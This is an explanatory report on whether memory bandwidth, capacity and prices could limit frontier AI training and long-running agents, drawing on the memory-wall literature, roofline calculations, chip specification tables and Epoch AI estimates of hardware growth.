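# Will memory limit frontier AI training and long-running AI agents? The evidence and the forecasts

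## What the memory wall is and what it could limit

The memory wall is the growing gap between how fast processors can do arithmetic and how fast memory can supply them with data. Past a certain point, a faster processor doesn't finish the job sooner, because the data arrive no faster. Computer architects coined the phrase in the 1990s for ordinary processors. AI engineers now use it for the chips that train and run large language models, the programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

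Since late 2025, people have also used "memory wall" to refer to the scarcity and high price of memory chips. Someone who says that AI is hitting the memory wall may mean the engineering gap, the shortage, or both. Either could in principle limit the training of frontier models, which are the most capable models of their day. Either could also limit agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter to work through a long task, keeping a growing record of their work for hours.

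### Where the term comes from

The name goes back to two computer scientists at the University of Virginia. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, started from the average time a processor needs to reach a piece of data:

*t*avg = *p* × *t*c + (1 − *p*) × *t*m

Here *t*c is the access time of the cache, a small fast memory on the processor chip, and *t*m is that of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The share of accesses that find their data in the cache is *p*. Wulf and McKee made the optimistic assumptions that the cache would always keep pace with the processor and would miss only data that the program had never used before. About one instruction in five refers to memory, so once the average access takes longer than five instructions, memory determines how fast the whole program runs. They then assumed that processors would get 80% faster each year and DRAM 7%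 faster, with a miss rate of 1% and DRAM four times slower than cache at the start. An average access would take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010, which put the wall less than a decade away.

They wrote that every earlier prediction that computers would stop getting faster had failed on some unstated assumption, and that theirs was "probably wrong too". They were wrong at least about the date. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) credited caches, which had grown from kilobytes to megabytes and become much more sophisticated, though it still predicted trouble as each chip gained more processor cores. TU Wien's critique, *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, identifies the main error as assuming a fixed miss rate. If programs go to DRAM less often as the years pass, the second term of the formula need not grow so sharply. The difference in growth rates was real, but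 engineers got round it for a long time by reusing data that the processor had already fetched. Much of the argument about AI chips is about how far data reuse can help them too.

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied the term to AI and broadened it to cover too little memory as well as slow memory, and the links between chips as well as those within a chip. They think the old prediction has come true for many AI tasks, above all for serving models to users.

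### Kinds of memory

Three properties of memory matter here. Capacity is how many bytes a chip or system can hold at once. Bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between memory and processor. Latency is the delay between requesting data and receiving the first bytes. One kind of memory can be strong in one property and weak in the others, so computers use several kinds together.

The approximate figures below for DRAM and flash come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by two Google engineers (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The SRAM figure comes from NVIDIA's launch description of the H100, a widely used AI chip (NVIDIA, 2022).

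| Kind of memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Read latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, on the processor chip | H100's shared cache | 0.05 GB | highest | lowest |
| HBM (high-bandwidth memory) | one HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Ordinary DRAM | one DDR5 server module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Flash storage | one card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | tens of microseconds |

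SRAM is the best of these in everything except size. It takes so much silicon per bit that the H100 has only 50 MB of shared cache, plus about 33 MB spread over its 132 processing units, while even a small language model fills several gigabytes. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without DRAM by filling very large chips with SRAM. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew those chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

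HBM is the compromise that nearly all large AI chips use. It consists of ordinary DRAM chips, stacked and mounted right beside the processor. The table shows that its latency is no better than a server module's, but it has about 32 times the bandwidth, through more than a thousand wires per stack. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two drawbacks. The stacks have to sit along the edges of the processor, where space is short, and the vertical connections through each layer take up area. SK Hynix, one of the few large makers, fits 85% more bits into a square millimetre of its DDR4, an ordinary DRAM, than of its HBM3.

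HBM is therefore more expensive per gigabyte, but it is hard to say by how much. Makers sell it under confidential contracts, as Stanford's *Memory Prices* notes, so published prices are analysts' estimates. One generation of HBM cost four to five times as much as ordinary server DRAM until the recent jump in DRAM prices began to narrow the gap, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce reported in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

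Flash is cheap and can store a lot of data, but reading from it takes hundreds of times longer than reading from DRAM. Repeated writing also wears it out, so it suits data that rarely changes.

Fetching data also uses energy. Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that one 64-bit access to off-chip DRAM uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Those figures are for an old manufacturing process, so the ratio between them is more useful than the exact values.

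### The roofline model

Whether a program runs into the memory limit or the arithmetic limit depends on how much it does with each byte it fetches. Engineers call this its arithmetic intensity: the number of operations (FLOP, for arithmetic on numbers with fractions) per byte moved from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned it into a simple upper bound:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

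On a graph, the bound rises with intensity and then levels off. A program under the slope is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic won't speed it up. Programs under the flat part are compute-bound and don't benefit from faster memory. The two parts meet at the lowest intensity at which a chip can reach its full speed.

For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. That speed requires matrices with a regular pattern of zeros in them, and the figure for ordinary dense matrices is half, about 989 trillion. The chip's HBM delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. So the corner lies at

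989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte.

The more recent B200 comes out at roughly 280 by the reckoning of the Belgian research institute imec, in imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?*

Williams and colleagues gave a small example of the memory wall. AMD replaced a two-core server processor with a four-core one that could do slightly more than four times as much arithmetic per second but had the same memory connection. The corner moved from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Programs that did one operation per byte had used the old chip fully, but according to the bound, they would run no faster on the new one.

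Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights, the numbers it learned in training, by lists of numbers that stand for tokens. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook How To Scale Your Model by Google DeepMind researchers, calculates the intensity of this work, which can be compared with 295. For a weight matrix with *D* rows and *F* columns, two bytes per number, and a batch of *B* tokens, the multiplication takes 2*BDF* operations and moves 2(*BD* + *DF* + *BF*) bytes. In large models, *D* and *F* are 8,000 or more. When *B* is much smaller than that, the weights (*DF*) make up nearly all the bytes moved, and the intensity is about *B* operations per byte.

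The intensity is then roughly the number of tokens processed together. With one token, an H100 can do at most about 3.35 trillion operations a second, a third of one per cent of its peak. It needs about 295 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. According to the same chapter, real H100s reach only 80–85% of their stated peak, which would lower the threshold to around 240 or 250 tokens if the memory ran at full speed.

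### What fills memory in training

A training run has to hold the model's weights, gradients, optimizer state and activations in memory. The gradients record how each weight should change after a batch of examples. The optimizer state summarizes past gradients to steady the next update, and the common Adam optimizer keeps two numbers per weight for this. The activations are the intermediate results of passing a batch through the model, which the computer keeps because it needs them again when it works backwards to find the gradients.

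All this exceeds the memory of one chip for any large model, so engineers divide it among many chips. They can also reduce the memory needed. Gholami and colleagues cite a method that discards most activations and recomputes them when needed, which cuts activation memory by up to a factor of five but requires 20% more computation. Another method, Microsoft's ZeRO, removes duplicate copies of the optimizer state across chips, which let its developers train models eight times larger in the same memory.

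Bandwidth is much less of a worry here because training processes so many tokens at once. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, spreading 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens over 128 chips gives each chip about 16,000 tokens, far above the threshold.

Memory can still limit training, though. As a run spreads over more chips, each chip gets smaller pieces of the matrices. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that arithmetic time then shrinks faster than the time for reading and writing memory. Eventually the memory traffic takes longer than the arithmetic, and utilization falls because the chips have to wait for data. Frontier training also now includes a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the attempts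 is inference, as Patel and colleagues stress, so it brings the memory problems of inference into training.

### What fills memory in inference

Inference, or running a finished model, needs memory for the weights and the KV cache, but not for the gradients, optimizer state and saved activations that training requires. To choose its next token, a model compares the latest token with every earlier one, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its key and its value. These do not change once computed, so the system stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context, and for a long context it can be about as large as the weights.

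Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel and builds the KV cache. One pass through the weights can process a prompt of a few thousand tokens, so prefill tends to be compute-bound, much as training is. In decode, the model generates one token per request at each step. For a single user, the chip has to read every weight the step uses and the entire KV cache to produce one token.

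Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel server processor. They compared GPT-2, which generates text token by token, with BERT-Base, which processes its text all at once. The two models have largely the same configuration and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took significantly longer at every text length tested because it fetched far more data. The tests used a batch size of one, the worst case, and the researchers acknowledge that large batches would change the results.

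Operators make decode affordable by batching. If 300 users each need their next token, the chip can read the weights once and use them 300 times. It can't do this with the KV cache, because each user has a different one. An exercise in How To Scale Your Model covers the general case, in which each member of a batch has its own matrix. The intensity then stays at about 2 operations per byte (with one-byte numbers) however large the batch gets. imec describes what happens as an operator adds users. At first, total output rises quickly and each user's text slows only a little. Later, the chip spends more of its time reading caches, each user's text slows sharply, and total output hardly rises.

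Limited memory capacity makes this worse. The weights and all the active caches have to fit into HBM together, so longer contexts leave room for fewer users in each batch. Patel and colleagues report that operators have served reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, at smaller batch sizes for this reason, making them somewhat less economical to serve. Mixture-of-experts models also strain capacity. They save arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, but every sub-network has to stay in memory.

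An agent session is a run of many model calls and tool calls that share one growing context. When the model calls a tool, for example to run a suite of software tests, decode stops until the results come back, which may take a moment or many minutes. The session needs no arithmetic from the AI chip during that time, but its KV cache remains in memory. The files and running programs that the tools work on also remain, usually in the ordinary DRAM of another server. The operator can leave the cache in HBM, where it takes up room that other users' caches could have used, copy it out to DRAM or flash and back, or delete it and run prefill again over the whole context when the tool finishes.

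The best option depends on the length of the wait. Patel and Singh calculate a cache of about 17 GB for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in an example with 128,000 tokens. The H100's standard link to the rest of its server carries 64 GB a second in each direction, so copying the cache takes at least a quarter of a second each way. That delay is negligible during a ten-minute test run, but copying isn't worthwhile for a file lookup that takes a twentieth of a second.

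### Three ways in which memory could constrain AI

The strongest claim is that memory puts a hard limit on scaling, so that beyond some size of training run or length of session, adding chips and money doesn't help. Good evidence would be a training run that gets no faster with more chips because moving data takes up all the time, or a useful context length that no arrangement of machines can serve at a tolerable speed. Falling efficiency would not be enough, because a developer can make up for it with more chips. If chips run at 20% of their peak instead of 40%, the developer needs twice as many to finish the same run in the same time, which is expensive but still possible.

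The claim that memory lowers efficiency, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work, is much milder, and the roofline model already predicts it for decode. Evidence for it would include utilization that drops as contexts lengthen or as a run spreads over more chips. Low utilization is weak evidence by itself, because chips also sit idle when they lack requests or the network is slow. A speed-up when only the memory improves is stronger evidence. NVIDIA's H200 comes close to a clean test. It has the same peak arithmetic as the H100 but, according to the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth instead of 3.35 TB/s. At the same batch size, a purely bandwidth-bound job should run about 1.4 times as fast on the H200, and a compute-bound job should run no faster.

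Memory might instead raise the cost of computing or slow its expansion, even if every chip ran at full speed. Rising contract prices for memory, and a rising share of memory in the cost of an AI chip, would support the claim about cost. Slower expansion is harder to show. The evidence would be finished processors that can't ship for lack of HBM, or chip makers that cut output for lack of HBM while they had orders, packaging capacity and customers with spare electricity. If packaging capacity or electricity ran out first, expensive memory might mostly move money from chip buyers to memory makers.

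The claims are related, because inefficient decode means more chips for the same number of tokens, and more chips need more HBM. But people too easily treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's finding that a shortage of HBM emerged in 2025 and should last until at least the end of 2027, and they read it as a strong signal that memory has become the binding constraint "both economically and technically". The shortage is evidence of an economic constraint, but it has no bearing on whether decode is bandwidth-bound. That depends on the intensity of the work, and it was just as true when HBM was easy to buy. Gholami and colleagues make a similar jump when they warn that larger models will soon be very challenging to train because the cost will be exponentially higher. Higher costs would halt scaling only if nobody were willing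 to pay them.

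## How fast memory has grown compared with computing power

The corner of the roofline is the number of operations per byte at which a chip reaches full speed. It rises whenever a chip's arithmetic speeds up more than its memory does, and it has risen a lot since the 1990s. Whether it is still rising depends on which chips you count and how many bits each number takes up.

### Trends up to 2023

Gholami and colleagues produced an often-quoted set of growth rates by fitting trends to the peak speed of server hardware, the bandwidth of its memory and the bandwidth of the links between chips (the interconnect) from 1998 onwards. Peak computing speed grew 3.0 times every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6 times and interconnect bandwidth 1.4 times. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 60,000, 100 and 30 times, so hardware at the end of that period could do about 600 times as many operations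 for each byte fetched from memory as hardware at the start.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports a smaller gap between memory and arithmetic growth. It covers 47 chips that researchers commonly used for AI between 2010 and 2023. Their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years (90% interval 2.1 to 2.6), their memory capacity about every 4 years (3 to 6) and their memory bandwidth about every 4.1 years (3 to 5). The arithmetic interval doesn't overlap the other two, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. In a second set of 1,948 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021, memory also grew more slowly than arithmetic speed, though the difference was smaller.

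Epoch's rates, converted to the first study's terms, are about 1.8 times every two years for arithmetic and 1.4 times for bandwidth. The two studies differ mostly on arithmetic, and number formats probably explain much of that difference. Epoch's trend uses 32-bit numbers throughout. Gholami and colleagues followed peak speed as chips moved to shorter numbers, and they credit the move from 32 to 16 bits alone with more than a tenfold gain.

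Epoch measured the gain from shorter numbers separately. On average, a chip ran about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit ones, partly because of new circuits built for multiplying matrices. But the chip could fetch only two times as many 16-bit numbers, or four times as many 8-bit ones, in the same time. Shorter numbers therefore let a chip do three to four times as many operations for each number it could fetch, on top of the slower trend at 32 bits.

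Memory has been harder to shrink than processors. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that the number of bits that fit on a given area of DRAM once doubled every 18 months, but has only doubled once in the past decade. Processor makers still fit 30–40% more onto the same area every two years. HBM has gained bandwidth mainly through expensive packaging, with more layers in each stack and more wires running to the processor. Its latest generation, HBM4, doubles the connection's width from 1,024 to 2,048 bits.

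### Micron's figures from 2026

More recent growth rates come from Raghu Sriramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, one of the three large DRAM makers. In August 2026 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip engineers, he said that the arithmetic speed of AI chips roughly triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026). He thought the gap might be getting worse.

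Micron sells HBM and is developing new packaging and cooling for it, so it benefits if customers believe that memory is the bottleneck. It is somewhat reassuring that Micron's rates are close to those of Gholami and colleagues, who had nothing to sell. But neither TrendForce nor ServeTheHome's live report, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), identifies the chips or years used to calculate them. ServeTheHome's reporter also noticed that a slide on HBM's progress across generations had no labels on its vertical axis.

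Sriramaneni's other figures help explain why bandwidth is hard to add. He described a new package with two GPUs (the processors used for most AI work) and eight HBM4 stacks of twelve layers each. Memory makes up about 90% of the package's silicon, counting every layer.

### Five recent chips

The specifications of individual chips are less regular than the trend lines. The table lists four generations of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, plus the H200, which is an H100 with better memory. Computing speeds are in trillions of operations a second on ordinary dense matrices.

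| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Operations per byte, 8-bit | Operations per byte, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 1,979 | – | 591 | – |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 1,979 | – | 412 | – |
| B200 | 180 | 8 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 563 | 1,125 |
| GB300 | 278 | 8 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Rubin | – | 22 | – | 35,000 | – | 1,591 |

The memory and 4-bit figures for the first four chips are from SemiAnalysis, except for the GB300's bandwidth. The table assumes this is 8 TB/s, like the B200's, because both chips use the same generation of HBM. The 8-bit speeds of the H100 and H200 are from NVIDIA's data sheets, as reported in *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, a page by GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips. The H100's 16-bit speed on matrices with zeros is also 1,979 trillion, because halving the bits and using the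 zeros each double its ordinary 16-bit speed of 989 trillion. The B200's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed. The GB300's 8-bit speed is calculated from Epoch AI's chip-sales data, which count each chip of its type as about 2.5 H100s.

The figures in the Rubin row are rougher because they are calculated from ratios. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts Rubin at 11 times the bandwidth of the A100, the H100's predecessor, and at least 56 times its low-precision arithmetic speed. The A100 had 2.0 TB/s of bandwidth and, going by Epoch's conversion, did about 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying gives 22 TB/s and about 35,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin. The second figure assumes that Wing VC compared 4-bit speed on Rubin with 8-bit speed on the A100.

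From the H100 to the GB300, NVIDIA made 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast and memory about 2.4 times as fast, so the gap between them barely widened. Memory capacity grew by a factor of 3.5 in the less than three years between the chips' first sales. That is much faster than the doubling every four years in Epoch's 2023 trend, so the trend is a poor guide to the chips that came after it.

Bandwidth on NVIDIA's top chips has also grown faster than Micron's rate. Rubin's 22 TB/s is 6.6 times the bandwidth of the H100, which came out about four years earlier, so bandwidth grew roughly 2.6 times every two years. One reason may be that a "chip" now contains more silicon. Putting two processors and more HBM into one package raises bandwidth per package even if no stack gets faster. It raises arithmetic per package in the same way, so this alone does not change the number of operations per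 byte.

### How number formats change the ratio

The last column of the table looks much worse than the one before it partly because it compares different number formats. Operations per byte more than triple from the H100 at 8 bits to the GB300 at 4 bits, but the chip also gets two numbers from each byte instead of one.

The batch size that a chip needs is a better guide. If each weight takes *b* bytes, multiplying a batch of *B* tokens by a large weight matrix takes about 2*B*/*b* operations per byte. The arithmetic units are fully busy when this equals the chip's corner, *R*, which means that

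*B* = *R* × *b* ÷ 2

For the B200, the format then drops out completely:

| Format | Bytes per number | Speed (trillion operations/s) | Operations per byte at the corner | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2,250 | 281 | 281 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 4,500 | 563 | 281 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,125 | 281 |

Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but the 4-bit speed of NVIDIA's GB300 is three times its 8-bit speed. The GB300 therefore needs a batch of about 312 tokens to stay busy at 8 bits and 469 at 4 bits. The A100 needs 156, the H100 295, the H200 206, and Rubin roughly 400 at 4 bits. From the A100 to Rubin, operations per byte rose about fivefold, while the batch needed to keep the chip busy rose about two and a half times. The gap between computing speed and memory speed did widen, but half of the apparent increase comes from using fewer bits per number.

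An operator can also store the weights in fewer bits without changing the precision of the arithmetic. On an H100 that stores weights in 4 bits and calculates in 16, a batch of about 74 tokens is enough for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights. If the KV cache stays at 16 bits, reading it takes as long as before, even though reading the weights gets faster.

Using shorter numbers also lets memory hold more of them. The H100's 80 GB holds 40 billion 16-bit numbers, and the GB300's 278 GB holds 556 billion 4-bit ones, almost 14 times as many. These gains can't continue for long, since few bits remain to remove. Gholami and colleagues found that models could run on 4-bit numbers with little loss of accuracy, but that using fewer bits was much harder. Once formats stop shrinking, chip makers will lose an easy way to increase speed, and their customers will lose an easy way to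 save memory.

### All AI chips counted together

In 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's total AI chip memory bandwidth by adding up the HBM bandwidth of all the AI chips shipped since 2022. The total was about 70 million TB/s and had been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year.

Epoch AI multiplied each quarter's shipments of a chip by that chip's bandwidth. The shipment figures come from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and cover NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The main difficulty is that NVIDIA reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, although the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share rose along an S-shaped curve, then simulated many versions of the curve with different midpoints, speeds and final levels. It gave more weight to versions that better fitted six pieces of public evidence. These included a report that the H200 was only just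 entering mass production in the second quarter of 2024, and NVIDIA's statement that it had sold 4 million chips of the two types outside China by October 2025.

The published 90% interval is 68 to 75 million TB/s, with growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. The interval is narrow because it covers only one source of error, uncertainty about which version of each chip customers bought. Estimates of how many chips were shipped are less certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the shipment interval for most chips is about twice the bottom, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the weakest.

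Epoch's figure for computing capacity is lower, at 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It counts capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many dense 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. The two rates suggest that bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic, which would greatly ease concerns about the memory wall.

However, the two rates measure different things. The 3.3 is the growth in quarterly sales, while the 4.1 is the growth of a running total that starts from zero in 2022 and so climbs steeply at first. Epoch's sales table allows a fairer comparison. Its entries add up to about 0.28 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity by the end of 2022 and about 18 million by late 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. NVIDIA's chips made up some 95% of the 2022 total. Their combined memory bandwidth was about 1.6 million TB/s, assuming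 2.0 TB/s for each A100 and 3.35 TB/s for each H100. Reaching 70 million TB/s from that level requires growth of about 3.5 times a year.

By that calculation, arithmetic grew somewhat faster than bandwidth. The average for all chips rose from roughly 335 operations per byte to roughly 510, both at 8 bits, in about three years. The calculation is rough, and Epoch has no data for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024, though it puts them at under 10% of production at that point. A rise makes sense because the 8-bit ratio is 312 operations per byte for the A100 and 591 for the H100. Replacing A100s with H100s would be enough to produce the whole increase.

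This is still a much smaller change than the fivefold rise from the A100 to Rubin. Epoch AI counts arithmetic at 8 bits, so its total excludes the extra 4-bit speed of the newest chips. Buyers also chose some chips with more bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed than the H100, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a ratio of about 436 operations per byte. Rubin had no effect because, according to Epoch, NVIDIA had not booked any sales of it by the end of July 2026. If Rubin's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, its ratio at 8 bits will be near 800 operations per byte, and large sales would raise the average again.

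Both totals grew mostly because companies bought more chips. Epoch's table lists about 0.9 million chips shipped by the end of 2022 and about 21 million by late 2025. A company that is short of bandwidth can get more by buying more chips, even if chips never improve, though some of the added computing power may sit idle.

Neither growth rate is a reliable guide to future growth. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. That is below the low end of the interval for its earlier estimate, which covered both the surge and the slower years after it. Epoch AI also found that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The estimate that bandwidth grew 4.1 times a year relies on the same kind of shipment data, so bandwidth growth has very likely slowed too. More recently,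 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for agent work, measured by an index that includes memory and the links between chips, grew nearly twice as much in a year as capacity for 8-bit arithmetic.

### What specifications leave out

These trends don't measure how much bandwidth programs need. A chip's ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth can double without slowing down a program that already does thousands of operations on each byte. Gholami and colleagues note, for example, that their finding about text-generating models may not hold for summarizing long documents, where the model mostly processes its input.

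Peak speeds also overstate how much data a chip can use. Training typically uses 20% to 70% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, according to Epoch's 2023 study, depending on the model and how engineers divide it among chips. If something else, such as the network, holds a chip to 40% of its peak, its memory has to supply data at only 40% of the rate implied by the roofline's corner.

The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth is partly a design choice. Gholami and colleagues point out that designers have concentrated on peak arithmetic and could trade some of it for a better balance. But a chip maker that wants to sell one product for training, prefill and decode has a reason to keep the extra arithmetic units, because those that are idle in decode are useful in the other two. A high number of operations per byte may therefore mean that arithmetic units were cheap to add rather than that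 bandwidth was too scarce.

The comparison can also understate memory's importance, because operations per byte leave out capacity. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, argues that agents can be limited by memory capacity while both the chip's arithmetic and its bandwidth are underused. Caches left in HBM during tool calls could have this effect.

NVIDIA's H200 shows how much memory capacity can matter. According to GMI Cloud, NVIDIA claims that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed and the H200's bandwidth is only 1.43 times as high, so bandwidth can't account for all of the gain. Capacity probably accounts for much of the rest. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 70 GB. If a single chip holds all of it, an H100 has 10 GB left for everything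 else and an H200 has 71 GB, enough for about seven times as many users' caches. The claimed speedup is the manufacturer's best case for one model, but it is larger than the chips' bandwidth or operations per byte would suggest.

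## Calculations of how large a training run can get

A training run needs enough memory to hold the model, and enough bandwidth to keep the chips busy as engineers spread the work over more of them. Published calculations suggest that large clusters have plenty of memory capacity. Bandwidth is a bigger concern, because moving data starts to take longer than the arithmetic at around 10²⁸ FLOP. Much of that limit comes from the network between chips rather than from memory, and estimates of it vary widely with the assumptions used.

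### Fitting a model into memory

The usual estimate is that training with the Adam optimizer takes 16 bytes of memory per weight. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) derived this figure in *ZeRO* for mixed-precision training, in which a chip does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but keeps 32-bit numbers for updating the weights.

| What the chips store | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|
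| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running estimate of how much the gradient varies | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Running a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 3 GB of memory for its weights, but training it takes 24 GB. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes 16 TB, which would fill 84 chips of 192 GB each and leave no room for activations.

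Engineers used to give every chip a complete copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so chips with 32 GB ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion weights, however many chips there were. ZeRO gives each chip only a share, or shard. Sharding the optimizer state cuts the memory needed per chip to as little as a quarter, and sharding the gradients too cuts it to as little as an eighth. Sharding the weights as well divides the memory needed per chip by the number of chips, but the chips have to communicate 50% more. With all three sharded across 1,024 chips, the trillion-weight model takes up 16 GB on each.

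A later version, *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), could fit a trillion-weight model on a single server with sixteen 32 GB GPUs by also using the server's DRAM and flash storage. Training such a model in a reasonable time is much harder. Rajbhandari and colleagues had estimated that even a thousand GPUs of that generation might need more than a year to train one.

Activations come on top of the 16 bytes, and they grow with the number of tokens that a chip processes at once. For the model with 1.5 billion weights, 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens produce some 60 GB of activations. Recomputation brings this down to about 8 GB, for 33% more arithmetic. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a cheaper method. One layer's activations take up

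*s* × *b* × *h* × (34 + 5*as*/*h*) bytes,

where *s* is the number of tokens in a sequence, *b* the number of sequences, *h* the width of the layer and *a* its number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens with one another. The second term comes from those comparisons, which use a lot of memory but are quick to redo. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 heads, a width of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the second term was 80. Recomputing only that part saves 80/114 of the activation memory, or 70%.

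Mixture-of-experts models need more memory than ordinary models for the same arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. At 16 bytes per weight, it needs about 11 TB, compared with 0.6 TB for an ordinary model that does the same arithmetic per token. Engineers can spread the experts over more chips, which uses network bandwidth, recompute activations, which takes more arithmetic, or move data to the server's DRAM, which uses bandwidth on the link to the server.

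NVIDIA's results suggest that extra memory capacity still helps. DeepSeek-V3 trained 18% faster per chip on the GB300 than on the GB200, while a smaller model, Qwen3-235B, trained only 6% faster. The GB300 has much more memory but only slightly faster 8-bit arithmetic. The larger model may have gained more because memory constrained it more, but NVIDIA may also have tuned the runs differently.

For a whole cluster, memory capacity becomes less of a problem as runs get larger. According to the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the most efficient use of computation is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. Ten times as many weights then require ten times as many tokens and a hundred times as much computation, but only ten times as much memory for the weights and optimizer state. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would train a dense model (one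 without experts) of about 15 trillion weights. That model would need 240 TB of memory. Finishing the run in three months would take about 6.5 million H100s operating at 40% of their 16-bit peak, and together they have about 2,000 times that much memory.

### Dividing the work among chips

A large cluster can hold the model, but its chips also need enough computation to do between exchanges of data. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run could get under this constraint. An experiment would have needed millions of GPUs, so they simulated training a simplified model, a stack of layers with two large weight matrices each. They left out the comparisons between tokens, which usually account for a small part of the arithmetic in training.

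Engineers can divide such a run in four ways, and large runs combine several of them.

| Method | What engineers divide | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch; each group of chips works on its own copy of the model | Gradients, once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | Each weight matrix | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Activations, wherever one group of layers hands over to the next |
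| Expert parallelism | The experts of a mixture-of-experts model | Activations, on the way to and from the experts in every layer |

Combining parallelism methods reduces communication because the number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method splits the work, while the traffic is closer to the sum. For example, the language model Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism (64 × 8 × 8).

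Pipeline parallelism has a problem of its own. The second group of layers can't start until the first has produced something, so engineers cut the batch into smaller pieces and feed them through one after another. With *p* groups of layers and *m* pieces, the chips in a simple pipeline are idle for this share of the time:

(*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*)

With eight groups, the chips are idle 47% of the time if there are eight pieces and 18% if there are 32. But using more pieces puts fewer tokens in each one, and the chip has to read its weights and update its stored gradients for every piece. A newer schedule nearly eliminates the idle time with about twice as many pieces as groups. It needs roughly twice as much memory, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the increase negligible because large clusters have so much memory.

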